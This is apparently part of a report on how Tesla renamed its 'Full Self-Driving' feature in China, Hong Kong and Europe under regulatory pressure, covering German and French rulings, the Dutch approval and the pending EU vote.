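Tesla had already begun to change its Chinese names. It first used a name that translates as "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving" and then removed "FSD", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China*. Tesla made that second change in March 2025, so the April meeting can't have caused it, though the February notice may have. Shop4Tesla's *Tesla Rebranding in China*, a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that Tesla also renamed its cheaper packages, such as Enhanced Autopilot, which became "Enhanced Assisted Driving". The blog attributes the changes to local regulations.

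In May 2026 Tesla replaced "Intelligent" with "Tesla" in the feature's Chinese name, which became 特斯拉辅助驾驶, or "Tesla Assisted Driving". Electrek describes Tesla's Chinese name changes as attempts to avoid regulators' attention. The latest change fits that explanation, because the Chinese word for "intelligent" is close to the "smart driving" label that the ministry had discouraged. However, no order directed at Tesla is known, and the company may also have wanted its brand in the name.

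Hong Kong is part of China but has its own traffic laws. When the mainland name changed in May, Tesla was still selling "Full Self-Driving" on its English-language site for Hong Kong, and the Chinese version used a phrase meaning "fully automatic driving function". Tesla could evidently have used the more modest mainland name there too.

### Munich and Paris

European authorities had objected to Tesla's language for a decade, usually after the product was on sale. In 2016 Germany's transport minister wrote to Tesla asking it to stop using the name "Autopilot", which he considered misleading (IBTimes UK, *Tesla must scrap 'misleading' Autopilot name, says German transport minister*), but Tesla kept the name.

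A German competition watchdog, the Wettbewerbszentrale, then sued. On 14 July 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled that Tesla's advertising gave buyers the false impression that its cars could drive without human intervention. The court banned phrases including "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving", but the ban was not final because Tesla appealed. Automobilwoche, a German trade newspaper, reported that the higher court would not hear the appeal until October 2021 at the earliest, and that Tesla was still using the name.

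Two years after the ban, Tesla appears to have won the right to use the language that the first court had called misleading. The news site InsideEVs reported the victory in August 2022 (Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*). A member of the Tesla Motors Club forum, laservet, later recalled that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had rejected the watchdog's complaint and that Tesla could go on using both phrases. A forum post is a weak source for a court ruling, but this one agrees with the press report that Tesla won.

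The French consumer authority, the DGCCRF, investigated Tesla's French subsidiary in 2023 and 2024 after customers complained through its online reporting service. On 24 June 2025 it announced that Tesla had misled consumers about fully autonomous driving, the availability of certain options and trade-in offers. It also found that sales contracts had faults, such as missing delivery dates, and that Tesla had been late in refunding cancelled orders. It gave Tesla four months to comply with its orders, and attached a penalty of €50,000 a day only to the one about autonomous driving.

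This gave the DGCCRF a faster weapon than a lawsuit, but the penalty was small for a company of Tesla's size. The European subscription costs €99 a month, so the penalty can be compared with what the software brings in:

penalty for a 30-day month: €50,000 × 30 = €1.5 million

subscriptions that bring in the same amount: €1,500,000 ÷ €99 ≈ 15,200

If Tesla expected more than about 15,000 French subscribers, a month's delay in the software's approval would cost it more than a month of the penalty.

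The four months ended in October 2025. The DGCCRF is not known to have collected any penalty, which would be consistent with Tesla having corrected the wording. But Tesla seems to have kept using the name after the order. A year later, 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom* (2026), a French news report, included France among the countries where Tesla was only then replacing "Full Self-Driving" on its website.

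### What the Dutch regulator approved

On 10 April 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands after testing it for more than a year and a half. It said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately. Sensors check where their eyes are and whether their hands are free, so drivers cannot read a newspaper. A driver who keeps ignoring the warnings temporarily loses access to the system. RDW also warned that the European and American versions are not comparable. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that the European version lacks "Mad Max", an American driving mode that can go well above the speed limit.

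Tesla needed special permission because existing European rules did not cover everything the software does. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation (2018/858) lets a national authority approve new technology that doesn't fit the rules if tests show it is at least as safe as they require. The approval is provisional and applies only in that country, though other member states can choose to accept it. Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

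The European Commission then asks a committee of all the member states, the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, to vote on approval for the whole EU. If the committee refuses, the provisional approval lapses after six months. If it agrees, the Commission would also have to start adapting the general rules on driver assistance, according to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. ETSC objects that the committee makes such a large decision in private.

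RDW gave more detail in June, after Dutch members of parliament questioned the minister. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW compared recent Teslas using the software with recent Teslas that lacked it, which is fairer than Tesla's comparison with the average American car. RDW also made Tesla report on the system's safety every month instead of once a year.

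In April RDW had called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it wrote "at least as safe", which is a weaker claim but all that Article 39 requires. By then nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging but says little about fatal crashes, which are rare. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths for every billion kilometres driven:

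average distance per car: 24,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 600 km

deaths expected at the ordinary rate: 24 million × 5 ÷ 1 billion = 0.12

Even if the software had been several times as dangerous as an ordinary driver, there might well have been no deaths.

RDW approved the feature as "FSD Supervised", although it could have demanded a new name first. It used that name in its own statements and explained that the car was not self-driving. Tesla changed the name only when it needed the votes of other governments, some of which disliked the old one.

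### Germany and the European vote

A Tesla policy manager was lobbying Swedish officials for those votes four days after the Dutch decision, before regulators there had seen any documents on the technology, according to *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, a Reuters investigation carried by ARY News. EVMagz reported that regulators asked whether the name "Full Self-Driving" could mislead drivers even with "Supervised" added. They also had doubts about speeding and icy roads.

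Sweden's consumer agency asked the country's transport agency to examine whether the marketing would make buyers think the car was fully autonomous. Italian officials wrote in internal correspondence that the name and Tesla's promotional material might suggest unsupervised driving, according to 中新经纬's *特斯拉欧洲市场放弃“全自动驾驶”，改为“辅助驾驶”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters reporting.

German Transport Minister Steffen Bilger held talks with Tesla over the objection in September 2026, and his ministry (BMV) published the result on 6 October. Tesla had offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", Nedelea reports, and the two sides had agreed that it could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent. In return, Bilger would push for prompt approval across Europe, according to BMV's *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*. Germany did not approve the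 software for its own roads when it announced the agreement.

The new name appeared on Tesla's European sites late on 8 October, according to *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026). Tesla also changed its online owner's manuals (Carscoops' *Tesla Drops ‘Full Self-Driving’ Name For ‘Assisted Driving’ In Europe*). Germany had wanted both a new name and the 10 per cent limit. Tesla changed the name within days, but Schock found no confirmed change to the software and no statement from Tesla on whether it would apply the limit.

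Germany could offer an important vote in return. EU approval needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of that population, so Tesla would find it hard to reach the population threshold without German support.

Eight countries had allowed the software by early October. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by 12 June, when the safety council wrote to most of the other governments, urging them to get answers about safety before doing the same (ETSC, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). Croatia, Czechia and Slovenia followed, and Slovakia was expected to be next. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026).

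"Three votes short" makes approval sound closer than it is, because it ignores the population threshold. The populations in this table are approximate.

| States in favour | Number | Population | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight that allowed it by early October | 8 | 57 million | 13% |
| The same eight and Italy | 9 | 116 million | 26% |
| The same nine and Germany | 10 | 200 million | 44% |
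| Needed for approval | 15 | 293 million | 65% |

Even if Germany and Italy supported it, Tesla would still need the backing of states with another 93 million people, considerably more than the population of France. Small countries could supply the missing votes but not enough of the population. 中新经纬 reported in October that France wanted further tests. A country that allows the software at home also does not have to vote for it in Brussels.

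The committee has not yet voted. It discussed the Dutch request at two meetings without a decision, and had set aside only 25 minutes for it on 6 October (Loupia, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, 2026). The next meeting was moved from 1 to 7 December, then to 15 December. Its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). The safety council still described the vote as only a possibility on 1 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

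Safety questions remain despite the new name. In early December the Commission confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

### What the different names show

Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site when it renamed the feature on its European sites, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) noted.

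| Market | Name at the last report | Main official pressure on the name |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Tesla Assisted Driving | National rules on names and advertising, from a ministry that approves cars |
| Hong Kong | Full Self-Driving | None known |
| European Union | Tesla Assisted Driving | Objections from governments whose votes Tesla needs |
| United States | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | California's licence case, which the DMV closed after accepting this name |

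Of Tesla's name changes, the European one has the clearest cause. A German ministry published the terms of a deal with Tesla, and two days later Tesla changed the name as agreed. The ministry has an interest in taking the credit, but the speed of the change supports its account. For the American changes, the evidence of the cause is mostly timing and what the company stood to gain.

In 2016, Germany's transport minister asked Tesla to drop the misleading name "Autopilot". Tesla kept it, and a German court's ban was overturned on appeal. Another minister made a similar complaint in 2026, and Tesla complied within weeks. Tesla may have responded differently because it was already selling Autopilot in Germany in 2016, whereas in 2026 it couldn't offer the new software there and needed Germany's support to offer it across the EU. But the two requests concerned different products, and by 2026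 a California judge had called "Full Self-Driving Capability" false, which may have made the name harder to defend anywhere.

It is less certain that American regulators would get the same result if they approved software in advance. Tesla has more to lose by renaming the feature in the United States, where it has advertised Full Self-Driving for ten years and has the most experience selling it. In most of Europe it had few or no users whom a new name could confuse. It also had a replacement ready, which it had introduced in China five months earlier. Tesla might have wanted one name for its foreign markets even without pressure from Berlin.

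The European software also has stricter limits than the American version, so "Assisted Driving" may suit it better. Both versions still require the driver to watch the road, and the German ministry based its objection to the name on that requirement.
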